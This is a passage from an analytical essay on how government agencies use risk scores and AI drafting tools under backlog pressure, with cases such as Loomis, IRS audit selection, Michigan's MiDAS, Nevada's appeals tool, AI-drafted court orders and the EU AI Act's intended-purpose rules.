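The court also required any sentencing report with COMPAS scores to give judges five warnings. First, the company treats its method as a trade secret, so nobody outside it can see how the tool weighs each factor. Second, the scores describe groups and can't identify a particular high-risk individual. Third, some studies had questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate members of minorities as high risk. Fourth, the tool compared defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a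 study to check it on people in Wisconsin. Fifth, its makers had not developed it for sentencing.

In the last two warnings, the court effectively admitted that it was allowing the scores to be used for a task and a population for which they hadn't been validated. The warnings are honest, but they don't help a judge much. A judge who learns that nobody has tested the scores in Wisconsin still doesn't know whether they are too high, too low or about right there. A 2017 comment on the case in the *Harvard Law Review* similarly argued that the warnings were unlikely to make judges weigh the scores properly.

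Neither a backlog nor a staff shortage seems to have led to the use of scores in sentencing. The court explained that probation and parole departments had used such tools first, and that a national effort to reduce reoffending and base decisions on evidence brought them into sentencing. Loomis had pleaded guilty, and the judge had a full report on him. The case shows that offices can go beyond validated uses even when they are not overworked, for example because a score looks scientific.

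### Choosing whom to audit

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can audit only a small share of tax returns, so it uses software to choose which ones. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Hadi Elzayn, Evelyn Smith and colleagues estimated taxpayers' race from their names and addresses, because the IRS doesn't record it. They found that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, although the software did not use race.

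Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment through the tax system for low-income workers. To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used IRS audits of randomly chosen returns. Because these audits show how much tax people owed, the researchers could simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit and see who would have been selected.

If the IRS had chosen the returns with the most unpaid tax, it would not have audited Black taxpayers at a higher rate. Three other policies tended to raise their audit rate. The first was to avoid audits that find nothing wrong, which favours returns very likely to contain some error, however small. The second was to look for wrongly claimed credits instead of all underpaid tax. The third was to limit audits of complicated returns, such as those with business income, which cost more to audit.

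In an invented example, one kind of tax return has an 80% chance of containing a $500 error, and a clerk can audit it by post for $100. Another kind has a 30% chance of containing a $10,000 error, but auditing it costs $500 because the auditor must understand business accounts.

| With a budget of $2,000 | Audits by post | Complex audits |
|---|---|---|
| Number of audits | 20 | 4 |
| Audits expected to find an error | 16 | 1.2 |
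| Expected money found | $8,000 | $12,000 |

The complex audits find more money for the same budget. But a manager who is judged on the number of audits, or on how many of them find something wrong, will choose audits by post. A manager who has plenty of clerks but has lost the staff who can read business accounts will do the same.

The Government Accountability Office reported in 2022 that the IRS's audit rate for individual returns had fallen from 0.9% for the 2010 tax year to 0.25% for 2019. IRS officials blamed a staff shortage and said audits of lower-income people were easier to keep up because they were more automated. In 2019 the commissioner, Charles Rettig, told the Senate that auditing credit claimants by mail was the most efficient use of available examiners.

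A staff shortage therefore helped to shape who was audited, as did years of pressure from Congress on the agency to reduce wrongly paid credits. There was no backlog in the ordinary sense, since nobody is waiting for an audit.

This is less clearly a case of use beyond validation than *Loomis* is. The software may have been good at finding returns with mistaken credits, which was the task the IRS had set for it. But the IRS is also supposed to collect unpaid tax fairly from everyone, and success at the narrower task didn't show that the agency was doing so. A tool can pass a test of how accurately it predicts its target even when the office chose the wrong target.

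In May 2023 the new IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's early findings supported the conclusion that it might be auditing Black taxpayers at higher rates. That September he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce postal audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit and some other credits. The agency also said it was using AI to help choose some of the country's largest partnerships for audit, which would bring far wealthier taxpayers under audit.

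Those audits need experienced people, but by March 2025 the IRS had lost or was about to lose 31% of its revenue agents, who carry out the complex audits, according to the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an official who represents taxpayers inside the IRS, reported in June 2025 that the agency's whole workforce had fallen by 26%, from 102,113 to 75,702. In January 2026 she put the loss at 27%.

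The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress in May 2025 that better technology and "this AI boom" could help the IRS collect more. In November 2025 Tax Notes, a specialist publication, reported that the IRS was introducing AI agents from the software company Salesforce in its legal, appeals and taxpayer advocate offices. These offices handle disputes and advice and don't choose whom to audit, so the AI agents don't do the work of the lost auditors.

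The cuts recreate the conditions in which the IRS came to rely on cheap postal audits. Its managers know about the problem this time, and a better selection model could help them use the remaining experts well. But a model that finds complicated tax evasion is of little use if nobody is free to audit the returns it flags. If postal audits of low-income claimants again make up a growing share of all audits in 2025 and 2026, the staff shortage will probably have undone the change Werfel announced.

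## Whether human reviewers keep control when cases pile up

Agencies usually answer criticism of their AI tools by saying that a person makes the decision. British ministers say this about asylum summaries, and Nevada officials say it about a tool that drafts rulings on unemployment appeals. Having a human decision-maker protects people only if that person really checks each case, and an office with a backlog has little time to do so.

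### Minutes per case

Suppose an office has 20 reviewers who each work 420 minutes a day, or 8,400 minutes in total. If a tool sends them 400 cases a day, they have 21 minutes for each case. If it sends 2,000, they have 4.2 minutes. The office would need 100 reviewers to keep spending 21 minutes on each case.

Suppose also that properly checking a file takes 15 minutes, the tool gets 5% of cases wrong, and reviewers catch four in five of the mistakes in the files they check.

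| | 400 cases a day | 2,000 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| Files checked properly | 400 | 560 |
| Mistakes the tool makes | 20 | 100 |
| Mistakes reviewers catch | 16 | 22 |
| Mistakes that take effect | 4 | 78 |

The caseload grows fivefold, but the number of uncaught mistakes grows almost twentyfold. This assumes that reviewers read 560 files chosen at random and sign the other 1,440 unread. They would catch more mistakes if they could tell which files were likely to be wrong. In practice they might skim every file, which could catch a wrong name but would probably miss an omitted fact.

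Reviews get shorter when someone sets a deadline for clearing the backlog. Without a deadline, the office can let people wait instead. An AI drafting tool makes such a deadline look achievable because the office can now produce decisions faster than its staff can read them.

### What experiments show about reviewers

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. In a commission error, the person follows the system's advice even though other evidence contradicts it.

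Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight, and compared their requirements with research on how people behave. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. Police in London who used live facial recognition, for instance, judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

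American judges, by contrast, often reject the advice. Many overrule a risk score that favours releasing a defendant before trial, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green counts these overrides as harmful. A judge may sometimes know something that the score leaves out, but that can't easily explain the racial gap.

Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Explaining a prediction, another obvious remedy, can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. He also thinks nominal human review can do harm, because the promise of oversight reassures the public about a flawed tool and shifts blame from the leaders who chose it to the official who signed off on the decision.

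Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found less deference to machines in a series of Dutch experiments. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and told some that an algorithm had made it and others that a human expert had. Participants did not favour the algorithm's advice over the expert's. But they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

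The researchers repeated the experiment with civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and did not find selective adherence. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade. The experiments also compare responses to one adviser with responses to another, so they don't show that people give the right weight to either adviser's advice.

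Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found in *'Just like I thought'* that public-facing officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their own professional judgement. This is better than blind trust, because an experienced official may reject bad advice. But if the official and the tool have the same bias, the official's agreement is no check on the recommendation.

These studies used predictions and scores rather than language models. Posner and Saran's 2026 experiment used GPT-4o, but it compared the model's decisions with those of judges and did not ask judges to check the model's work. A reviewer has more to check in a draft ruling than in a score, since any citation or quotation could be wrong, but a well-written draft may look as if someone has already checked it.

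### When the score on the screen was wrong

The best evidence that reviewers can catch mistakes comes from a technical fault in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which produces a child welfare score from 1 to 20. Since August 2016, staff on the county's hotline have seen this score when deciding which calls to investigate. For a time, the fault fed wrong information into the calculation, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. Researchers could hardly have done this deliberately, because children's safety was at stake.

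*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals and compared them with those shown to staff. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff chose to investigate almost 60% of the referrals whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. They had apparently noticed a danger that the displayed score understated. Among the investigated families in that range, social workers then offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low and to 15% of the others.

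Staff were worse at resisting scores that were too high. The tool labelled the riskiest referrals "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated. They investigated 66% of the referrals with this label, and 57% of those that had it only because of the fault. Not all of these latter investigations were mistakes, because a family just below the threshold may well need a visit. The score also covered only part of what staff had to consider, so a decision that matched the corrected score could still be wrong.

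De-Arteaga and colleagues credit several features of the office. Staff had heard or read the allegation, and had time to look up the county's records, where the correct information still appeared. They had also learned the job before the office had the tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues weren't sure that people hired later would do as well. Other research they cite suggests that people rely more on a tool when they are short of time or their tasks are complicated. So Allegheny's results may not hold in an office that has five times as many cases or has lost its experienced staff.

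### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without a person

Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, allows a rough comparison between decisions made by computer alone and those involving staff. From October 2013 to August 2015, it identified supposed fraud, deciding many cases itself and referring others to an investigator. The state later rechecked 62,784 fraud findings that the accused had not appealed, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

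| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Findings rechecked | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Number reversed (approximate) | 34,200 | 9,900 |

The better-known 93% error rate for the computer's decisions comes from an earlier, partial review. That review covered 22,427 cases, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

Cases that involved an investigator had about half the error rate of cases that didn't. Investigators may not have caused the difference, because cases were not randomly assigned. The computer may have been left with the kinds of case in which its evidence was weakest, or investigators may have received the harder ones. A reversal also didn't always mean that the person owed nothing. In most reversals, the agency found that the person had received money by mistake but had not intended fraud. An investigator can ask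 the person about intent, while a computer that compares wage records has little evidence of it.

Even when an investigator was involved, nearly half of the findings were wrong. By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had rechecked 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872, according to its progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of those reversals, the agency had originally averaged the person's quarterly wages, which helps to explain the errors. Robodebt involved the same mistake with yearly earnings.

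The quarterly total doesn't show which weeks a person worked, however long an investigator studies it. To find out, the investigator needs the weekly payroll record or the claimant's own account. So extra time would not have been enough in Michigan unless investigators used it to get better evidence.

The agency had a backlog. According to a September 2014 report cited by Government Technology, cases from the old computer system made up 33% of the agency's workload. MiDAS was judging cases from as far back as 2007. But the state also wanted MiDAS to reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), so workload was at most part of the reason for automating.

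Michigan stopped deciding fraud cases by computer alone in August 2015. Some of the people accused that way waited almost nine years for a $20 million settlement.

### Nevada's five-minute rulings

Nevada's backlog began in 2020, when weekly unemployment claims rose from the usual 20,000 to 200,000, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* reported that in 2024 the state still had more than 10,000 undecided appeals, including about 1,500 from the pandemic. Shorey's figure of 40,000 is much higher, perhaps because it covers a different period.

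That August the state approved a contract with Google for the drafting tool. A referee, the state employee who hears the appeal, would have to approve each ruling.

Estimates of the time saved have varied. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) reported an estimate that a ruling would take five minutes instead of three hours. By May 2025, state officials were telling Route Fifty that the process was four times quicker, which would cut three hours to 45 minutes. *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* (The Nevada Independent, March 2026) gives the most useful figures. The tool takes five minutes, and the referee's check can add another 10 to 30. Without AI, a ruling takes between ten minutes and several hours.

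With the tool, a ruling should take 15 to 35 minutes. A three-hour ruling would be ready five to twelve times faster, but a ten-minute ruling would take longer than before. The total time saved depends on how many appeals are complicated, and those are also the ones in which a referee most needs time to check the draft.

A critic quoted in the headline of Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* said the hoped-for time saving "only happens if the review is very cursory". That is true of the five-minute figure, which leaves no time for review, but it is too pessimistic about long cases, because a half-hour check would still save more than two hours of a three-hour job.

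Nevada's referees have an advantage over Michigan's investigators because they heard the evidence themselves. A referee who remembers a claimant's explanation can notice that the draft leaves it out. The state would lose this advantage if it gave drafts to reviewers who had not attended the hearing.

The contract requires at least 90% of the tool's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers. At exactly that rate, 10,000 appeals would produce 1,000 wrong drafts for referees to catch. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to use all the documents. Christopher Sewell, who runs the employment department, said his staff had fixed both problems and that he wanted accuracy somewhat higher than the contract requires. Such tests measure the quality of the drafts but not how often referees notice a bad one.

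Nevada had hoped to start using the tool in the summer of 2024, but testing delayed it until at least the spring of 2026, and the total cost reached $2.6 million. This is some evidence against the workload view, because an agency with thousands of overdue appeals waited rather than use a tool that made too many mistakes. By the time the agency was ready to start, the backlog had subsided, so the original reason for accepting the tool's risks was much weaker.

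*Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion article in The Nevada Independent, has since described the tool as in use and criticized the lack of an opt-out for claimants. The times above are still officials' estimates. State senator Skip Daly worries about what will happen after the first few months: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Only a record of how often and why referees change the drafts could show whether their approval means much.

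### Two court orders that nobody had checked

Two federal judges had to withdraw rulings in the summer of 2025 because of AI mistakes, even though federal judges have their own legal staff and more authority than a benefits official. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had issued an opinion in a securities case on 30 June, and Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had issued an order on 20 July that temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes. The errors included misquoted state law, invented quotations and references to people who had no part in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

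Both judges described what had happened in letters that the court administration passed to Senator Chuck Grassley. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without telling anyone. Neals had banned such use, but only orally. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order.

In both chambers, drafts normally go through several rounds of review, in which staff also check the citations. Both times, the court published an early draft that had not gone through this review. Neither judge explained how this happened or said whether he had read the draft before it was published.

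Automation bias may explain why the intern and the clerk trusted the tools, but the rulings were published because nobody reviewed the citations. More training in how to spot AI mistakes would not have helped much, but a system that blocked publication until a named person had recorded the citation check might have helped.

In both cases, lawyers caught the errors. The defendants in Mississippi asked Wingate to clarify his order, and he replaced it three days after issuing it. In New Jersey, a defence lawyer wrote to Neals on 22 July, just over three weeks after the opinion came out. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the opinion's errors came to light when lawyers tried to cite it in another case. People appealing decisions about unemployment benefits often have no lawyer to read the ruling closely, so a benefits agency can't rely on the same safeguard.

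There is little sign that a backlog caused either failure. Wingate mentioned his "very busy docket", but he blamed the failure on the missed review. Neals didn't mention his workload.

Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently and staff to attach a printout of every cited case. The printouts should stop invented cases, but someone still has to read the real ones to catch false quotations. Neals put his ban in writing, which makes it clearer, but it still depends on staff obeying it, and the intern had already broken both his rule and the law school's. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors thought courts would gain more by learning to use AI.

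The court administration sent interim guidance to all federal courts on 31 July, after both rulings. The guidance, as the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described it to Grassley, recommends that users independently verify everything AI produces and warns them not to delegate core judicial work to it. The advice is sensible, but both chambers already had a rule that someone should check every draft.

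### What makes a review real

Reviewers need enough time to check a case, and managers can find out how long that takes by timing experienced officials who don't have the tool's answer. Reviewers also need the source record, such as the payslips, transcript or cited cases, rather than the tool's account of it. Allegheny's staff could correct a wrong score because the right information was on another screen, but Michigan's investigators seem to have often worked from the same misleading wage totals as the computer.

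Authority to disagree also matters, but formal permission may not be enough. A reviewer may have to write a page of reasons to reject a draft but click only once to accept it. With 4.2 minutes per case, that difference could lead reviewers to accept drafts they would otherwise reject. Allegheny's staff often rejected the "mandatory" label even though they needed a supervisor's approval, so a small obstacle doesn't always stop reviewers from disagreeing, but those staff weren't working at that pace.

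An office also has to measure what its reviewers change. The override rate isn't enough, because an override can introduce a mistake as well as remove one:

final accuracy = tool's accuracy + share of cases put right − share of cases made wrong.

Suppose two offices use a tool that gets 90 of every 100 cases right, and reviewers in each office change 10 decisions.

| Per 100 cases | Office A | Office B |
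|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong decisions put right | 7 | 4 |
| Right decisions made wrong | 3 | 6 |
| Final decisions that are right | 94 | 88 |

Both offices could report that their staff reject the tool's advice 10% of the time, which looks like real oversight, even though claimants in Office B would have been better off if the reviewers had done nothing. Only a blind check of a sample of cases would show the difference between the offices. Green proposes that agencies be required to show that their reviewers improve decisions before adopting a tool.

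The time a proper check takes limits how many cases an office can truthfully say a person decided. At 15 minutes per file, 20 reviewers working seven hours a day can decide 560 cases. If 2,000 arrive in a day, the office can hire more reviewers or let people wait. If it signs the other 1,440 without a proper check, those are automated decisions, even if the letters carry a reviewer's name.

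## Whether AI shrinks the backlog

If AI helps an office clear its backlog, staff should have time to check cases properly again, and managers lose a strong reason to delegate more to AI. But AI may also add to the caseload, because the people who submit cases can use it too, and a chatbot can write an appeal in about a minute.

### What a 20% gain does

Suppose an office receives 1,000 cases a month and decides 900. It has a backlog of 5,000, which grows by 100 a month. An AI tool then raises output by 20%, to 1,080 decisions a month, so the backlog shrinks by 80 a month:

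months to clear = backlog ÷ (cases decided − cases received) = 5,000 ÷ 80 = 62.5

Even though the tool works as promised, the office needs about 63 months to clear the backlog. Of the 180 extra decisions it makes each month, 100 only keep the backlog from growing, and the other 80 reduce it. Small changes in the number of new cases or decisions each month can therefore make a big difference to how long this takes.

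| What happens | Received | Decided | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 1,000 | 900 | Grows by 100 a month |
| Tool adds 20% | 1,000 | 1,080 | Clears in about 63 months |
| Tool adds 30% | 1,000 | 1,170 | Clears in about 29 months |
| Tool adds 20%, arrivals rise 5% | 1,050 | 1,080 | Clears in about 167 months |
| Tool adds 20%, arrivals rise 10% | 1,100 | 1,080 | Grows by 20 a month |
| Tool adds 20%, one in six staff leave | 1,000 | 900 | Grows by 100 a month |

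In the last row, the backlog grows as fast as it did without the tool, but the office now depends on the tool. This happened to the invented sickness benefits office because it cut its staff to match the time saved.

### The slowest step

An office can't decide cases faster than its slowest step allows. If AI lets clerks prepare 1,300 cases a month but the office has judges and rooms for only 900 hearings, it still decides 900, and the other 400 wait for a hearing.

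A tool may also speed up a step that takes only a small part of the total time. The Home Office's asylum summaries saved 23 minutes per case in the pilot. If an official spends eight hours on a claim (an invented figure), that saving would raise output by about 5%. In the office above, decisions would rise from 900 to 945 a month, and the backlog would still grow.

When one step speeds up, cases may pile up at the next. According to the Migration Observatory's *Asylum hotel numbers remain high as asylum processing cuts one backlog*, the number of people waiting for a first asylum decision almost halved during 2025, from just under 125,000 to around 64,000, but the number waiting for an appeal doubled in the year to September 2025, to just below 70,000. The number of people receiving asylum support has risen slightly since mid-2024, because many who left the first queue joined the second.

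The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* estimates that faster decisions account for about a third of the upward pressure on asylum appeals since the mid-2010s, and that a rise in asylum claims accounts for most of the rest. The institute's researchers expect the flow of appeals to slow as the Home Office runs out of old claims.

In 2024–25 tribunal judges adjourned about one in four immigration hearings on the day without reaching a decision. The Institute for Fiscal Studies can't tell how often the cause was late evidence, poor case management or a more complicated case. A tool that drafts rulings would not help where evidence was missing, but one that checked files before the hearing might.

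### When AI makes it easier to apply

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for signs that the public's use of AI is already straining government services by increasing the number or complexity of requests, a problem they call agentic flooding.

A language model with web search listed 2,288 services in 12 countries where flooding might be happening. Further model runs gathered and criticised the evidence, and a person reviewed the results. A case stayed in only if there was a plausible way for AI to make the service easier to use, demand had changed to match, and an official or a reputable outside source had publicly blamed AI. Of the 2,288 cases, 84 passed, fewer than one in 25. Officials blamed AI in 58 of those.

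In 87% of the cases, people used a language model to write legal-sounding text with little effort and did everything else by hand. Requests became more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%. Some submissions to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Longer submissions can cancel out a tool's benefit even if the number of cases stays the same. If each case takes 20% more work, the office that had reached 1,080 decisions a month falls back to 900.

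Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require officials in many countries to have made the same mistake independently. That is a fair point, but the officials may not be very independent, since they read similar news and chatbot prose is easy to notice and blame. The paper does not claim that AI caused the surges. Only 25 of the cases have figures over time, and some of those rises began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The search also collected only positive cases, so it can't show what share of services have the problem, and it may well have missed cases that nobody publicly blamed on AI.

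In 21 of the 84 cases, governments introduced AI tools explicitly in response to the surge. This is some of the most direct evidence that rising demand leads governments to adopt AI. Nearly all of these tools handle a single step. British planners have used one to analyse the sentiment of large numbers of public comments, and Brazilian officials have used AI to detect AI-generated fake medical certificates. Neither tool decides a claim, although a sick worker could lose her benefit if a detector wrongly rejects a real certificate. Schmitz and colleagues didn't measure how well the responses worked, so we can't tell from their data whether governments took these tools beyond validated uses.

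In 14 cases, or 17%, governments made it harder to apply. Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. An agency can introduce a fee much faster than it can redesign a service, and fees have worked in earlier surges, so Schmitz and colleagues don't think flooding poses a severe operational risk to governments. They worry more about who gets shut out, because fees and in-person appointments mostly deter people who are poor or less comfortable with computers. Fees also do little to stop a 4,000-page submission from someone willing to pay.

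The services most at risk are those that offer money and have relied on difficult forms to keep demand down, such as tax refunds and court claims. If a state has used paperwork to limit a programme without openly cutting it, as Herd and Moynihan describe, a surge in claims may come from eligible people whom chatbots have helped to apply, rather than from abuse. The office still has to decide these claims, and it may have budgeted on the assumption that many of these people would never apply.

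### Judicial review

In England and Wales, someone who thinks a public body has acted unlawfully can ask a court for judicial review. Guy and Tomlinson (2026), in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, count 2,630 applications in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the year's total would be 5,260, which is 44% more than the 3,647 in 2025 and 78% more than the 2,953 in 2024, although Guy and Tomlinson give the increases as 36% and 56%.

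Mr Justice Chamberlain, the judge in charge of the Administrative Court, told a meeting in June that he suspected people without lawyers were filing claims with the help of AI. 2 Hare Court (2026), a set of barristers' chambers, describes a case before another judge in which a claimant without a lawyer used the word "academicity". The judge had never read the word before that week, when another unrepresented claimant submitted a similarly formatted document. This suggests that both claimants used a chatbot, but it doesn't show whether they would have gone to court without one.

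Guy and Tomlinson think it would be striking if AI had a large effect on judicial review, because it is a more formal step than complaining to a public body, which usually costs little or nothing. They suggest checking the permission stage, where a judge decides whether a claim may go to a full hearing. If chatbots are producing many hopeless claims, judges should be refusing permission for a larger share than before.

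The test is useful but can't settle the question alone. A chatbot may also encourage someone with a good case who would otherwise have given up, so AI could raise the number of claims without raising the share refused. Recent figures are also very incomplete. Legal Futures' *County court delays continue to fall, figures show* (2026) reports that only 209 of the 1,305 applications received in January to March 2026 reached the permission stage in that quarter. Judges granted permission in 42 and refused it in 123. The claims they reach first may be unusually urgent or unusually weak, so that refusal rate isn't a fair comparison with a full year's. It would also help to know whether the increase came mostly from people without lawyers, as Chamberlain's theory predicts.

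The rise may have other causes. The Law Society's president links it to cases about education, housing and homelessness, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Judicial review claims rise significantly*. Local Government Lawyer's *Second quarter of 2026 sees 42% rise in judicial review applications* (2026) reports that local councils faced 410 of the roughly 1,300 applications in April to June, slightly more than the Home Office did. A housing shortage could produce such claims without AI, but a family facing eviction might also ask a chatbot what to do, so the subject of the cases doesn't rule out AI.

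Tomlinson and Meers (2026), in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, say it isn't clear whether, where or how far AI is responsible for rising caseloads. They want researchers to find out how it might be raising them, for example by making people aware they can challenge a decision or helping them with the paperwork. The courts need more capacity if people are discovering rights they always had, but better early advice would be cheaper if chatbots are persuading them to bring hopeless claims.

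A record number of cases may have nothing to do with chatbots. County courts received 571,250 claims from April to June 2026, the most in any quarter since the series began in 2009. Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Justice attributed the increase mainly to claims over parking on private land.

### How far behind the tribunals are

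Tribunals in the UK had 887,000 open cases at the end of June 2026, 16% more than a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). The number of separate disputes is smaller, because 467,000 of the cases are employment claims that the tribunal groups together, often against a single employer. The three large queues below give a better idea of the problem. The last column shows how much output would have had to rise to stop each queue growing.

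| April to June 2026 | Received | Closed | Extra output needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit appeals | 46,000 | 31,000 | 48% |
| Immigration and asylum appeals | 22,000 | 17,000 | 29% |
| Single employment claims | 14,000 | 6,100 | 130% |

A tool that raised output by 20% would not have stopped any of these queues from growing. The immigration tribunal would have come closest, partly because it received 21% fewer appeals than a year earlier.

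The extra capacity needed to stop a backlog from growing can change quickly. The Institute for Fiscal Studies calculates that about 13% more capacity would have kept the benefit appeals backlog from growing between 2021–22 and 2024–25. New appeals then rose by 55% in a year, and the tribunal needed 48% more output to keep up. A tool bought to provide the original 13% would have fallen far short.

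The Ministry of Justice gives no cause for the jump and says it is too early to know whether it will last. Claimants won 60% of the benefit cases decided at a hearing, the same share as a year before. But the cases closed in April to June were on average 37 weeks old, so most of them began before the surge. Results from 2027 will be better evidence of whether the new appeals are as strong as the old ones.

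The Institute for Fiscal Studies explains the longer-term rise in appeals about support for children with special educational needs without mentioning AI. It attributes 56% of the increase since 2016–17 to parents making more requests for support, and the rest to a greater tendency to appeal. Appeals per 100 requests rose from 7.7 in 2016–17 to 18.1 in 2025–26. Chatbots may have contributed in the last few years, but parents already had a strong reason to appeal, since nearly all who pursue their case get at least part of what they want.

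The tribunals close far fewer cases per sitting day than in the early 2010s, possibly because the cases are harder, but the rate has been fairly flat since 2018–19. The recent backlog therefore comes mostly from additional cases. The rise in cases began without AI, but the public's use of AI may be adding to it.

### Asylum decisions since the rollout

Electronic Immigration Network reports that, by Open Rights Group's calculation, the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month from April 2026, when it gave all caseworkers the summary tool, than in the same period of 2025. The average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. If the tool was meant to speed up decisions, these figures look very poor.

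But they can't be credited to the tool, because the Home Office also had far fewer claims to decide. The number of people waiting fell by 56% in the year to June 2026, and new claims fell by 21%, according to the Electronic Immigration Network.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. An office receives 1,000 claims a month and decides 1,360 because it is also working through a backlog. A year later, the backlog is gone and new claims have fallen by 21%, to 790 a month. The office can now decide only 790 claims a month, so its output has fallen by 42%, even if every official works faster.

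The real ministry still had 32,401 cases waiting in June, so a lack of claims may not explain the whole drop. Departing staff could have contributed, and so could the tool, if officials spent more time correcting its summaries than the summaries saved them. The longer gap between interview and decision is also ambiguous, because officials who have finished the easy claims are left with older and harder ones, and deciding those raises the average time.

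Supporters of the tool can't credit it with the shorter queue either. The Home Office reports that the queue had already fallen by 48% during 2025, before the summaries were in general use. The policy search chatbot may have helped in the second half of that year, but nobody has separated its effect from that of everything else the ministry was doing.

The Home Office lost the pilot's comparison group when it gave the tool to everyone at once. It could create a new one by withdrawing the summaries from randomly chosen caseworkers for a few months, and then compare their output and decision quality with everyone else's.

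### Queues that did fall

The largest recent success in these figures is the queue for first asylum decisions, which fell from nearly 119,000 people in July 2024 to 41,000 by the government's latest count. The Home Office attributes the fall to restarting decisions, which had almost stopped, and doesn't mention AI.

The backlog of administrative appeals, in which people challenge decisions by public bodies, had fallen even faster, from 313,000 in 2013 to 140,000 in 2014, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies. The government had removed some rights of appeal and sent other disputes elsewhere. From October 2013, most people refused a benefit had to ask the benefits department to reconsider before going to a tribunal.

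That rule still keeps many cases out. Personal independence payment is a disability benefit, and 30–40% of people who ask for a decision on it to be reconsidered are turned down and never appeal. Some of them probably had weak claims, but others may have given up money they were owed, since about 65% of those who did appeal in 2025–26 got a better result. The same low backlog figure can mean that an office has answered people's claims or that it has discouraged them from asking.

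The panel that decides applications for legal gender recognition seems to have reduced its queue in a better way, partly by closing cases faster. Its open cases fell by 32% in the year to June 2026, to 1,100, according to the Ministry of Justice. Applications had spiked a year earlier and then dropped by 41%, while the number of cases the panel closed in a quarter rose from about 260 to 590. It granted full certificates in 87% of those cases, slightly more than before, so it didn't gain speed by refusing a larger share of applicants. The official figures don't show how the panel sped up. The queue is also very small, and the panel receives fewer new cases in three months than the benefits tribunal does in a day.

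A shorter queue may not lead an agency to delegate less to AI. The Home Office went ahead with its asylum summaries, and Nevada with its drafting tool, after their backlogs had eased. By then both had paid for the tools and still hoped to save staff time, which they could do even without a backlog.

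## Whether rules can keep a tool to its validated use, or withdraw it

An office may keep using its tool in the same way after the backlog has gone, so limits on its use have to come from elsewhere. Several governments have tried to set such limits through laws or orders to their own departments.

| Rules | What calls for a new test | Who checks first | Can a backlog justify an exemption? |
|---|---|---|---|
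| EU AI Act (high-risk rules, from December 2027) | A new purpose or a substantial modification | Usually the supplier | Not by itself |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Agencies reassess throughout use | The agency's own AI chief | Possibly |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A change in what the system does or how widely it applies | The department, plus outside reviewers for riskier systems | No such ground |
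| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Nothing | The agency | There is no test to be exempt from |

### Intended purpose in EU law

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating validated use. Its main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, include some that control access to essential public services. The Act also lists many tools for asylum claims, visas and court decisions. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must state the system's intended purpose. The definition of intended purpose, which the European Union's *Article 46* reproduces, covers "the specific context and conditions of use" as well as the task. An agency that uses the system must follow the provider's instructions.

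According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, an agency also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk, or if it substantially modifies a high-risk one. The agency must then do the assessment the law requires before use. The original provider must tell the agency about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing, unless that provider had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

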